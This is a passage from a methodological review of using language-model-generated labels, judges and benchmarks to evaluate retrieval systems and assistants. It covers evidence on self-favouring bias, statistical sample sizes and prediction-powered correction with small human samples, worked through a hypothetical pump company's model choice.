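The same issue arose in a dispute about the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages. Using 77 submissions from 19 teams, they concluded that generated labels could replace human ones for ranking systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the data and found that tau was 0.89 for all systems but 0.51 for the best 20, which means that the two sets of labels put about a quarter of the pairs among those 20 in opposite orders. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels was fifth by human labels.

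Some of this drop is unavoidable because the systems are so close and people labelled only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz had no second set of human labels for the best 20 systems, so nobody knows whether two human assessors would have agreed at 0.55 or at 0.80. Their result still shows that the overall 0.89 is not evidence that the labels can identify the best system.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro reached a similar conclusion with SynDL in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2025, first released in November 2024). They scored systems by nDCG and by average precision, which only distinguishes relevant from irrelevant passages and puts more weight on finding all the relevant ones. The table shows their results for tau and for AP correlation, the top-weighted measure introduced earlier.

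| Year of the track | nDCG: tau | nDCG: AP correlation | Average precision: tau | Average precision: AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Otero and colleagues describe the top-weighted values as significantly lower. That description is fair for average precision, where the mean falls from 0.76 to 0.64, but less so for nDCG, where it falls only from 0.86 to 0.82. On a stricter measure that depends mostly on the first three or four places, the values for nDCG were above 0.9 in two years and between 0.54 and 0.69 in the other three.

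The human and generated labels in this comparison also belong to different queries, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if people had labelled everything. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) found a tau above 0.9 for GPT-4o's labels on the 2019 and 2020 tracks, and the scores deviated mainly among the weaker systems. Errors at the top therefore don't occur in every collection, but testers need to check for them.

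Otero and colleagues also found that many pairs of systems did not differ significantly with human labels. With generated labels and the same number of queries, 36% to 67% of these pairs differed significantly in nDCG. They call these differences false positives, which assumes that the human result is correct. A test with 43 queries misses many real differences, so some of the false positives may be real. Even so, a researcher who used generated labels would have reported many improvements that the human labels did not support.

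### Systems built on language models

Many rerankers are now language models. They do nearly the same job as a model that labels passages, so the two may make the same mistakes. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested for this with seven language-model rerankers, a simple word-matching method and six artificial rankings. One of the artificial rankings sorted the passages by their human labels, and the other five added deliberate errors to that order. The table gives tau between rankings from human labels and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. The first row is calculated from the published scores.

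| Panel | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Seven language-model rerankers | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Six rankings based on human labels | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| All 14 systems | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Gemini ranked the systems within each group fairly well but placed every language-model reranker above every artificial ranking. As with the shared answer style in the RAG retrieval experiment, an advantage common to all rerankers does not change their order relative to one another, but it reverses some pairs when rerankers are compared with artificial rankings.

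Balog and colleagues interpret this as a large bias towards language-model rerankers. However, the artificial rankings also had an advantage when scored with the human labels, because they were built from those same labels. Parry and colleagues turned their new human labels into rankings and scored them with the original labels. These rankings reached an nDCG@10 of 0.76 to 0.81 on the 2019 queries, about as high as the best language-model systems, whereas the artificial ranking without added errors had scored 0.89. Using a second human's labels would probably have reduced that ranking's lead too, so only part of the reversal is due to Gemini.

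Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test, using competition entries from the 2023 track, in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. They found that generated data often overestimated systems built on language models, especially when GPT-4 supplied the labels. *SynDL*, an earlier paper with several of the same authors, however, found that systems built on GPT did not rank higher with GPT-4's labels.

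The two findings can be reconciled, because *SynDL* looked at ranks, while the later study also looked at scores. The later study estimated that GPT-4's labels raise nDCG by about 0.21 in general. The extra gain for GPT-based systems was only 0.018, with a standard error of 0.016, so it could be due to chance. On average precision, GPT-based systems had a small but significant extra gain of 0.032, while systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027. Most of the overestimation therefore applies to all systems, and the paper concludes that relative comparisons may suffer less than absolute scores.

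An extra gain of 5 points on nDCG would still be within the margin of error. About a fifth of the pairs in the 2023 panel are that close, so the study can't rule out a bias large enough to change the order of similar systems. A bias can also leave the ranks unchanged. Judging by their names, the two best systems of 2023 used GPT-4, and they were already at the top, so a bias in their favour couldn't have moved them past any other system.

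The bias becomes severe when a system uses the labelling method itself. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by reordering every 2024 system's results with UMBRELA's labels, then scoring the systems with the same labels. Among the best 60 systems, tau with the human ranking fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. The reordering also raised the systems' scores under human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it. A team from one of the two researchers' universities had already shown that the weakness can be exploited. Its entry, designed around language-model labels, came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human ones.

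### Specialist collections in 2026

The pump company's documents are technical, and specialist subjects may be harder for a general-purpose labeller. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared nDCG@10 rankings from generated labels with those from human labels. The rank correlation (rho) was at least 0.91 on a set of financial questions and on a set of general ones, but only 0.64 to 0.82 on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection. The paper attributes the lower correlation to the gap between a general model and specialist assessors.

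The evidence from legal collections is more favourable but indirect. In *STCALIR*, Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of 105,201 passages from Algerian legal texts. People wrote its 100 queries, several retrieval and reranking models selected ten passages for each, and people then checked the selections. Hatem and colleagues report taus of 0.82 to 0.89 for 11 systems, or three to five reversed pairs out of 55, on Mr. TyDi, an existing Arabic collection of general questions. They used Mr. TyDi because no human-labelled Algerian legal collection was available, so it is unknown whether the legal collection ranks systems as well.

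Its labels also favour the procedure that created them. People only labelled passages that the full procedure had placed in its top ten, so its score was almost certain to be high. It finds 97% of the relevant passages in its first ten results, compared with 62% for simple word matching. A new system would get no credit for finding a better passage that nobody had labelled.

*NormasTCU* (2026) compared several labellers on a Brazilian Portuguese collection with 15 systems. Language models' labels kept the systems in much the same order when ranked by the share of relevant documents in the first ten results (tau of 0.79 to 0.87). One human annotator disagreed more strongly with the reference, moving its third-best system to ninth place. The choice of measure can matter as much as the labeller. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which generated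 labels preserved the ranking by nDCG but not by precision or recall in the first ten results.

### What carries over to language models

Incomplete labels affect tests of language models in the same way. An answer key that lists only one of several correct answers is like a sparse label, as with the textbook question that had many valid equations but only one in its key. Changing queries and labels separately is also useful outside search. For example, the pump company could have its engineers answer the generated questions, then compare the ranking based on their answers with the ranking based on the generated ones. If the engineers' answers restored the inbox ranking, the questions would be sound and the problem would be in the generated answers.

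The high correlations don't carry over so easily to the company's choice among four serious candidates. Search competitions compare dozens of systems, from simple word matching to pipelines that use the best available language models, and teams often submit several variants. The company's candidates are more like the best 20 systems of 2024, where tau was 0.51, than like the whole field, where it was 0.89.

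Search evaluation also has some protection against labeller bias that tests of written answers lack. Two systems that retrieve the same passage receive the same label for it, and neither wrote it, so a labeller can favour a system only through the passages that system retrieves. The five assistants write their own answers, so a judge model's scores can also depend on each assistant's wording, length and style.

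## Does a generated benchmark favour the model that wrote it?

Suppose candidate B writes the pump company's test questions and answers, and also acts as the judge model. If this raises B's score by more than A's real lead, the company will install the wrong assistant. Experiments have found gains large enough to change which model wins, mostly where the writing model's own labels or verdicts decided what counted as correct. The gains were mostly small or hard to tell from chance when software or other models checked the answers.

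### How a writing model can gain

B may interpret questions in its own style more accurately, and it may choose topics on which it performs well. Either advantage changes the ranking only if other models don't share it. Much of B's style and knowledge is common to all large language models, which makes the test easier for every candidate. This shared effect is part of the shift b in the earlier formula, so it cancels when two models are compared.

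Wrong labels do more damage because a model gains a point when it repeats a mistake in the answer key, while models that answer correctly lose one, as in the earlier example of mislabelled pump questions. If B wrote the key, B is the candidate most likely to repeat those mistakes.

A judge model can also affect the ranking by favouring its own wording, or that of other models from the same developer. This raises only some scores, whereas general leniency raises them all.

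### The bias factor

Comparing B's score on its own test with its scores on other models' tests isn't enough, because the tests differ in difficulty. In 2024, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, the bias factor:

normalised score = model's score on a test − panel's average score on that test

bias factor = normalised score on the model's own test − its average normalised score on the other models' tests

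In the invented example below, three candidates each write a test and take all three.

| Model | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| C | 76 | 62 | 82 |
| Average | 82 | 68 | 82 |

B scores 8 points lower on its own test than on the others because its test is much harder for all the models. Compared with the average, though, B does better on its own test. It is 4 points above the average there and 2 points below it on each of the others, so its bias factor is 4 − (−2) = 6 points, or 0.06. A and C have the same bias factor. The real gaps in this example are 4 points between A and B and 4 between B and C, so a gain of 6 puts B first on its own test.

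The bias factor requires no human data, but this also means it can't detect an advantage that a model has on all generated tests, regardless of which model wrote them.

Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that small models favour themselves slightly and large ones do not, but their table gives little support for this. The recalculated averages below use the published values for the six datasets.

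| Model | Published average | Recalculated average | Without the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3-70B | -0.095 | -0.016 | -0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B | -0.038 | -0.035 | -0.022 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.030 |

The published figure for Llama-3-70B is the sum of its six values rather than their average. With the correct average, the smaller Llama model has a lower bias factor than the larger one, and both are negative. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that the larger GPT model also has the higher bias factor. Only the Mixtral pair fits the claim that smaller models favour themselves more, and most of the difference between those two models comes from the tweet dataset, where Mixtral-8x7B has a bias factor of 0.223.

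They also suggest that complex tasks produce more bias. But the highest average bias factor over the six models is 0.052, for the intent-detection dataset ATIS, while the average for finding names in political texts is almost exactly zero. Over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, the bias factor averages 0.013, and 22 are positive. With only a few hundred items per test, an average this small is weak evidence that models favour the benchmarks they wrote.

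### Wrong labels in multiple-choice tests

Later experiments found larger effects. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, the system that generates multiple-choice questions without source documents. They compared the results with those from the human-written tests MATH and MMLU-Pro. Their measure divides by the panel's average instead of subtracting it:

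self-bias = (own-test score / panel average on that test) − (human-test score / panel average on the human test)

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the panel averages 70% on both tests, a self-bias of 0.10 equals about 7 points.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. To isolate style, they had each model reword the human questions and kept the human labels. To isolate topics, they took each model's own questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and label them, as a stand-in for people. To isolate labels, they had each model label the human questions.

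| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total, measured separately | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so the division is only approximate, but wrong labels clearly matter most.

Wrong labels help the model that wrote them because it tends to give the same answer twice. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a doubtful question 90% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. Each labels the question once and later answers it again. A matches its own label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and B matches its own 68% of the time. They match each other's labels only 26% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, the models' agreement with their own labels is never lower than their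 agreement with labels from the group as a whole.

The human tests in this study weren't neutral either. Relative to the panel, several models did worse on almost all generated tests than on the human one. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had an unfair advantage on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro, probably because they had seen the questions in training. For these models, comparing generated tests with human ones understates self-favouring. The bias factor avoids this problem because it compares generated tests only with each other.

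### Texts and judges in translation

A translation test has no answer key, so the model that wrote it can gain an advantage only through the texts and the judging. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated these two effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three translated every text into English. Either the model that wrote the texts or an independent scoring program judged the translations. In a separate test, the models judged translations of human-written texts.

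The table shows each model's average rank on the benchmarks it wrote minus its average rank on those written by the other two models. A value of -0.5 means that the model ranks half a place higher on its own benchmarks.

| What the model supplied | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| Judging only | -0.302 | -0.443 | -0.303 |
| Texts and judging | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

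Each of the three models ranked itself first when it supplied both the texts and the judging. In the combined ranking from the three tests, the models are within a tenth of a place of each other, so even moderate self-favouring was enough to decide which model came first.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources, the texts and the judging, reinforce each other. The combined effect is larger than the effect of the texts alone for every model, but larger than the effect of the judging alone only for Claude. Judging seems to be the larger source, although the comparison is loose because the texts differ.

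The measure also exaggerates how much a test favours the model that wrote it. Suppose three models are equally good, and each test ranks its own writing model first and ties the other two at 2.5. Each model then has a value of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, although its own test raises it only one place above its true rank of 2. The remaining third of the measured effect comes from the other models' tests, which rank it half a place too low.

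Self-favouring mostly disappeared when the models wrote English texts and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited command of the less common languages, which makes each model fall back on a few patterns of its own. In one of Gemini's Aymara texts, for example, a single word repeats dozens of times, and Gemini's translation leaves out the repetition. But Gemini did this only slightly more often than the other models. For 89 such texts by Gemini, 77 of its own translations still contained repetition, compared with 81 of GPT's and 84 of Claude's.

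The pump company can't assume that English questions are safe. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge chatbot prompts. They describe self-favouring as near zero in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's values were -0.205 in English and -0.208 in Korean, almost the same as its -0.218 in Bemba. None of GPT's three values is marked as significant.

### Tests with little self-favouring

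Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions for *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026), which ask whether a software version satisfies a stated requirement. Chen and Liu discarded the models' answers and kept only questions on which two independent programs agreed, so wrong labels could hardly have affected the results. Five of the six tested models did 3 to 10 points better on questions from their own family than on those from the other two families, but none of these differences was significant. Gemini did significantly worse on its own questions, by 14 points. With only 60 questions per family, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the study can't rule out an own-family advantage large enough to matter.

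These differences also aren't corrected for difficulty. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, point out that a model family that writes hard questions will seem to do badly on its own test. They had eight models write computer-science questions for twelve models to answer. GPT models did 2.6 points better on their own family's questions than on others, Qwen models did 3.1 points worse, and Claude did 9.1 points worse. Claude and Qwen had written the two hardest sets.

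After subtracting each set's difficulty, as the bias factor does, seven of the eight families are within about 1 point of zero and Claude is at about -6. This correction is rough because the published difficulty figures cover only items that software could score. Zheng and colleagues had removed about 14% of the questions, including some with apparently wrong labels. That removal may explain why so little self-favouring remained.

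*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) likewise reports almost no family advantage when GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models wrote tests of finding anomalies in texts. It also reports that no family came first on its own test, but this is weaker evidence because a poor model can gain several points from a family advantage and still come last. Bommarito also found no consistent own-family advantage in SHELF.

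### What the remedies achieve

Using a separate judge is the easiest remedy to justify. In the translation study, judging with an independent program instead of the model that wrote the benchmark reduced self-favouring by more than half on average, from -0.37 to -0.15. The reduction was largest for Claude and small for GPT.

The separate judge should preferably come from a different developer, although not every judge favours models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that real differences in quality can look like family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* subtracted human ratings and the verdicts of unrelated judges to remove the effect of these differences. After this correction, none of the three model families it examined showed a significant preference for its own answers.

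Excluding the model that wrote the benchmark from the ranking removes its direct advantage, though related models may still benefit. Xu and colleagues used tests written by their three strong models to rank three weaker ones, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, on translation from Bemba. All three tests gave the same order. The gaps between the weaker models were large, so this is only mild evidence that the method would work for models with similar scores.

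If every candidate has to stay on the panel, the company can score each one using only questions that other models wrote, but it must then correct for difficulty. In the invented example, leaving out each model's own test gives raw averages of 77 for A, 80 for B and 69 for C. B comes first because its own test, which is left out, is the hardest. Normalising the scores gives averages of 2, -2 and -6, which restores the correct order.

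Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies together. They pooled the writing models' lists of topics, had the models reword one another's questions, and gave each writing model the other models' answers so that it could revise its labels. They then mixed the tests, weighting them equally or giving more weight to those that agreed best with the mixture. The table also gives Pearson's r between scores on the generated and human tests.

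| Method | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: r | Language: self-bias | Language: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With all three corrections | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| With an equal mix of tests | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| With a weighted mix of tests | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Revising the labels alone lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, less than one would expect if wrong labels are the main cause. One reason is that the model that wrote the benchmark still made the final decision, and the share of correct labels, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

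Mixing achieved most of the reduction, largely through dilution. If five models each write a fifth of the test, a model's advantage on its own questions affects only a fifth of its score. So self-bias in an equal mix fell from 0.031 with three writing models to 0.008 with seven. Adding questions alone did not reduce self-bias, which stayed at 0.021 when Yuan and colleagues quadrupled the size of an equally mixed test.

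Grounding questions in documents, as Majurski and Matuszek did, should make wrong labels rarer and limit the choice of topics. But none of the experiments on self-favouring described above compared the same writing model with and without documents, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Grounding doesn't help if the same model also judges free-form replies.

More varied texts reduced self-favouring in the translation study but did not always remove it. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied texts by each model with the 50 most repetitive. With the independent scoring program, self-favouring shrank from -0.240 on the repetitive texts to -0.170 on the varied ones for Gemini, and from -0.296 to -0.195 for GPT. It disappeared for Claude. But when Claude judged its own test, its value on the varied texts was still -0.600.

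### When mixing writing models fails

A test that mixes writers is unfair if only some of the candidates write for it. Suppose B and C each write half of the test in the invented example, and A writes nothing. A then averages 77 and B 76, so A's real lead of 4 points shrinks to 1. Either all the candidates should write equal shares or none should write. The shares matter as well as the number of writers. In SHELF, 25 models wrote documents, but one supplied 47.7% of the total.

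Mixing writing models also can't remove a bias they share. Maheshwari and colleagues recommended averaging over several writing models, but their results show little benefit. Across their datasets and measures, the averaged test had a mean rho of 0.81 with the human ranking, compared with 0.79 for a test from a typical single writing model. For partial F1 on the political texts, the averaged test had a rho of 0.20, while the six single-model tests had a mean of 0.37. With six models on the panel, these values are noisy, but they are what one would expect if the writing models make similar mistakes.

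A weighted mix could amplify a shared bias. Yuan and colleagues' method gives less weight to a test that disagrees with the others, even if that test is closest to human data. *AutoBench* has a similar problem because it gives more weight to a model's verdicts when the panel rates that model's answers highly. Loi and colleagues warn that this could create an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce shared weaknesses.

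Some habits that language models share are hard to notice because they look like common sense. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write 94 questions that each offer a default option and a more distinctive one, and found no sign that this distorted GPT-5.5's own result. The paper's larger concern is that any language model that writes such questions may share the tested models' assumptions about which choice is normal. Bommarito raises a related concern about search, where neural retrievers tend to rank model-written texts above equivalent human ones. Adding more writing models to SHELF would not remove that preference, because every document would still come from a language model.

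## What does generated data save, and how can a small human sample check or correct it?

Using more models to write the test can't reveal a bias that all of them share, so someone still has to compare the generated test with human data. The lowest published prices don't include the cost of that comparison.

### What the published prices include

Francis and colleagues spent £7,771.83 on the human survey answers for MIMDE and £442.87, or 5.7% as much, on the generated ones. But the generated answers depended on the human ones, which supplied the insights for the prompts as well as the examples. Someone without human data would first have to pay for a pilot survey and for people to read the answers.

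Labelling seems to have cost more than writing. About 1,000 people spent 11 minutes each on the survey at £11.47 an hour, or roughly £2,100 in total. That leaves about £5,700 of the human data's cost, most of it presumably for the 1,875 annotators, who labelled eight answers each. If the two datasets were the same size, three human labels for every generated answer would have raised the cost of the generated data from £443 to about £6,100 and cut the saving from 94% to 21%. Checking a random 300 answers at the same rate would have cost about £340 and given a good estimate of how many requested insights were missing.

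Gill and colleagues describe language models as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdworkers for building benchmarks like theirs. They still paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to the generated questions, or $1.40 per answer, with three people answering each question. Only 44 complete CondaQA bundles and 50 complete DROP pairs remained after filtering, so the human answers cost about $19 per complete group of linked questions. The blind comparison of generated and human-written items cost another $256. These figures exclude the researchers' own time, including the time one of them spent judging 421 questions and 926 edits while the team developed and tested its prompts.

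The lowest cost figures cover only computing. Majurski and Matuszek report that an average run with GPT-4.1, their most expensive model, cost $16, half for creating the test and half for running it. Developing the method took about twice as much computing as the final experiments.

*YourBench* reports that imitating seven MMLU subjects cost less than $15 in total and less than $2 per subject, but both figures cover only the use of language models. The human check of 2,000 generated questions was separate and used other documents. With three ratings per question, at the $1.40 per answer that Gill and colleagues paid, it would have cost $8,400. The two tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the check clearly cost far more than the generation.

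### Writing, checking and running

Generation mainly reduces the cost of writing questions and answers. Suppose an engineer's hour costs the pump company $60, and answering a customer's question from the manuals takes ten minutes. Answering 200 questions from the inbox then costs $2,000. A model can write 200 questions with answers for a few dollars, but an engineer needs perhaps three minutes to check each one against the manual. If 15% fail the check, as in *YourBench*, the engineers must check 235 questions to keep 200, which costs $705. The company saves about 65%, compared with almost 100% if nobody checked the questions.

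A generated question costs about as much to run as a human-written one. The total cost of running a test can rise, because cheap questions make large tests tempting. If five models answer 3,000 questions ten times each, a judge model must mark 150,000 replies. EvalBuilder's short tests would have reduced this cost, but most of them ranked the models poorly.

### How many human items a choice needs

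Suppose one model would answer 70% of all customers' questions correctly and another would answer 75%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each model answers its own random sample, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

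The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Two separate samples would require 2,500 labelled questions in total. If both models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference is typically about half as large, according to Wang's measurements. About 625 labelled questions are then enough, a quarter as many.

Asking each question several times also helps, and it requires no new labels. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions under favourable assumptions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

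The company's four serious candidates are harder to separate. They score around 80% and lie 2 points apart, so comparing two neighbours takes about 3,100 shared questions. Comparing all four also means making six pairwise comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order hold up only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by six, which raises the number of questions needed from 3,100 to about 4,800.

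The company can choose with less evidence than this by installing whichever model scores higher on the sample, even if the difference isn't significant. The probability that this is the better model depends on the real gap divided by the standard error of the difference. With 100 shared questions, the 75% model scores higher than the 70% model about 87% of the time. For two candidates near 80% that are 2 points apart, the better one scores higher about 69% of the time, and the wrong choice is only 2 points worse. A few hundred human-written questions can therefore support a sensible purchase, although they can't establish the order of four similar models.

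### Correcting machine labels with human ones

The company may have thousands of real questions but only enough money to label a few hundred. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, combine a small number of human labels with many machine labels to estimate each model's score. They use a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which measures the machine's average error on the human-labelled questions and subtracts it:

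estimate = average machine verdict on N real questions + average (human verdict − machine verdict) on n labelled questions

Suppose a judge model marks 80% of candidate A's answers to 5,000 inbox questions as correct. Engineers check A's answers to another 200 inbox questions and mark 148 of them, or 74%, as correct. The judge marks 164 of the same 200 answers, or 82%, as correct, so it overestimates A's accuracy on this sample by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

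This estimate is more precise than the engineers' 74% alone. Its variance, with V for the variance of single verdicts, is

variance = V(machine)/N + V(human − machine)/n

Suppose the judge accepted 20 answers that the engineers rejected, and rejected 4 that the engineers accepted. The variance is 0.16/5,000 + 0.114/200 = 0.0006, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for the 200 human verdicts alone. To reach 2.4 points without the judge, the engineers would have to mark about 320 answers.

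If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than the machine verdicts remove. Boyeau and colleagues therefore give the machine verdicts a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × average machine verdict on N + average (human verdict − λ × machine verdict) on n

variance = λ² × V(machine)/N + V(human − λ × machine)/n

The best weight minimizes the variance. In the example it is about 0.74, and the 200 human verdicts combined with the machine verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 350 human verdicts would alone. If the machine verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is 0 and the machine verdicts don't affect the estimate.

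Even unlimited machine verdicts can't replace the human sample. If r is the correlation between human and machine verdicts on single answers, the most that n human verdicts can be worth is

effective number of human verdicts = n / (1 − r²)

An r of 0.5 adds only a third to the sample, while an r of 0.9 makes it about five times as large.

The measured gains were moderate. Boyeau and colleagues took data with human labels or laboratory measurements, hid most of them, and compared their estimates with the results from the full data. For five image classifiers and seven protein models, the method improved the estimates about as much as 50% more labelled data would have. With a fixed weight of 1, its estimates for the protein models were worse than those made without the machine labels. For 20 language models that people had compared in Chatbot Arena, the gain was 20% to 25% with GPT-4o mini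 as the judge, and up to 35% with other judges.

The rankings also came closer to those from the full data. But Boyeau and colleagues counted models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, so part of this improvement comes from having fewer ties. The method may not have put fewer pairs in the wrong order.

To compare candidates A and B, the company can apply the formula to the difference between the verdicts on their answers to each question. If the judge favours B's style, the correction uses the engineers' verdicts to remove that bias on average. With gains of 25% to 50%, the company would need about 420 to 500 shared questions instead of the 625 in the earlier example. This estimate is optimistic, because the gains come from other measures, and a judge may be worse at detecting differences between two models than at scoring one.

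### Why the correction doesn't repair generated questions

The correction works because the 5,000 questions and the 200 labelled ones come from the same inbox. Suppose the company replaces the 5,000 with easier, generated questions, and the judge accepts 95% of A's answers. On the 200 labelled inbox questions, the judge's acceptance rate is still 8 points too high. The corrected estimate becomes 95 − 8 = 87%, although A's accuracy on inbox questions is about 72%.

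Labelling more inbox questions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the judge's error more precisely, and most of the mistake comes from the questions. If the generated questions are easier for some candidates than for others, their ranking can be wrong too.

Boyeau and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail when the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from different populations, and they offer a version of their method that adjusts for such differences. But reweighting cannot add a kind of question that the generated set lacks, such as customers' vague messages.

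*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method to test whether a model meets a fixed requirement, such as the pump company's 90% standard. The method relies less on machine labels when they are inaccurate. Under certain conditions, it provably needs no more real data than either a test without machine labels or an earlier method that uses them. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) analyses how generated data can help estimate a single model's error from a small labelled sample. Neither result guarantees that generated questions will rank several models correctly.

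The approach is also older than *AutoEval Done Right*. As Boyeau and colleagues acknowledge, in 2023 Saad-Falcon and colleagues used prediction-powered inference in ARES, a system for evaluating and ranking retrieval-augmented systems.

### Judging a generated set without labels

If the company can't afford any labels, it can still compare the generated questions with unlabelled ones from the inbox. In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested several measures for this kind of comparison, but on training data rather than test data. They used each measure to rank generated training sets without labels, then trained a model on each set and tested the model on real data. For four of the measures, the table gives the average rho between the measure's ranking and the ranking by results on real data.

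| Task | Hard to tell from real data | Small statistical distance | Varied content | Language model's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Image classification | 0.05 | 0.33 | -0.30 | 0.08 |
| Web navigation | 0.11 | -0.02 | -0.11 | 0.15 |

The first measure uses a simple classifier to distinguish generated inputs from real ones, and the set ranks higher if the classifier often fails. The last uses one language model to describe how the two samples differ and another to judge single examples using that description.

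The measures were moderately successful for short texts and nearly useless for web navigation. Chen and Zhong recommend the language-model comparison for complex tasks, but its rho for web navigation was only 0.15. Choosing the three highest-ranked training sets raised web navigation accuracy from 25.8% to at most 26.5%. The abstract reports a gain from 30.4% to 38.4%, but this is for only one of the three databases in the query task. Across all three, the best measure raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%.

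It is uncertain whether these measures would work for test sets, which have to rank models correctly rather than teach them a task. SHELF's documents were much easier to classify than human-written texts, but they still ranked the embedding models fairly well. Conversely, generated questions can look exactly like customers' questions but have wrong answers. A classifier that easily separates the generated questions from the customers' is still a useful warning, because the company can check which words or topics distinguish them.

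Another method tests the scoring instead of the questions. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, studied automatic metrics, which score a text by comparing it with a reference. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites human reference texts with a specified amount of damage, from level 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to level 5 (severe errors).
2. Each metric scores the rewritten texts. A good metric should give lower scores to the more damaged ones.
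3. The metrics are ranked by how closely their scores follow the damage levels.

Eigler and colleagues compared this ranking with the usual one, which orders metrics by their agreement with human ratings. They call Spearman's rho between the two rankings the meta-correlation. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 on a multilingual collection of questions and from 0.21 to 0.87 on an English one. For summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage. For most translation pairs it was only about 0.3 to 0.5.

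Czech to Ukrainian translation was an exception, with values of 0.79 to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues attribute this partly to a fault in one group of metrics, which discarded Cyrillic letters and so failed on Ukrainian. Their failure made the ranking easier to predict, much as the phone-sized model did in the pump company's panel. The study also included several versions of each metric, so the comparison is less informative than you would expect from the number of data points.

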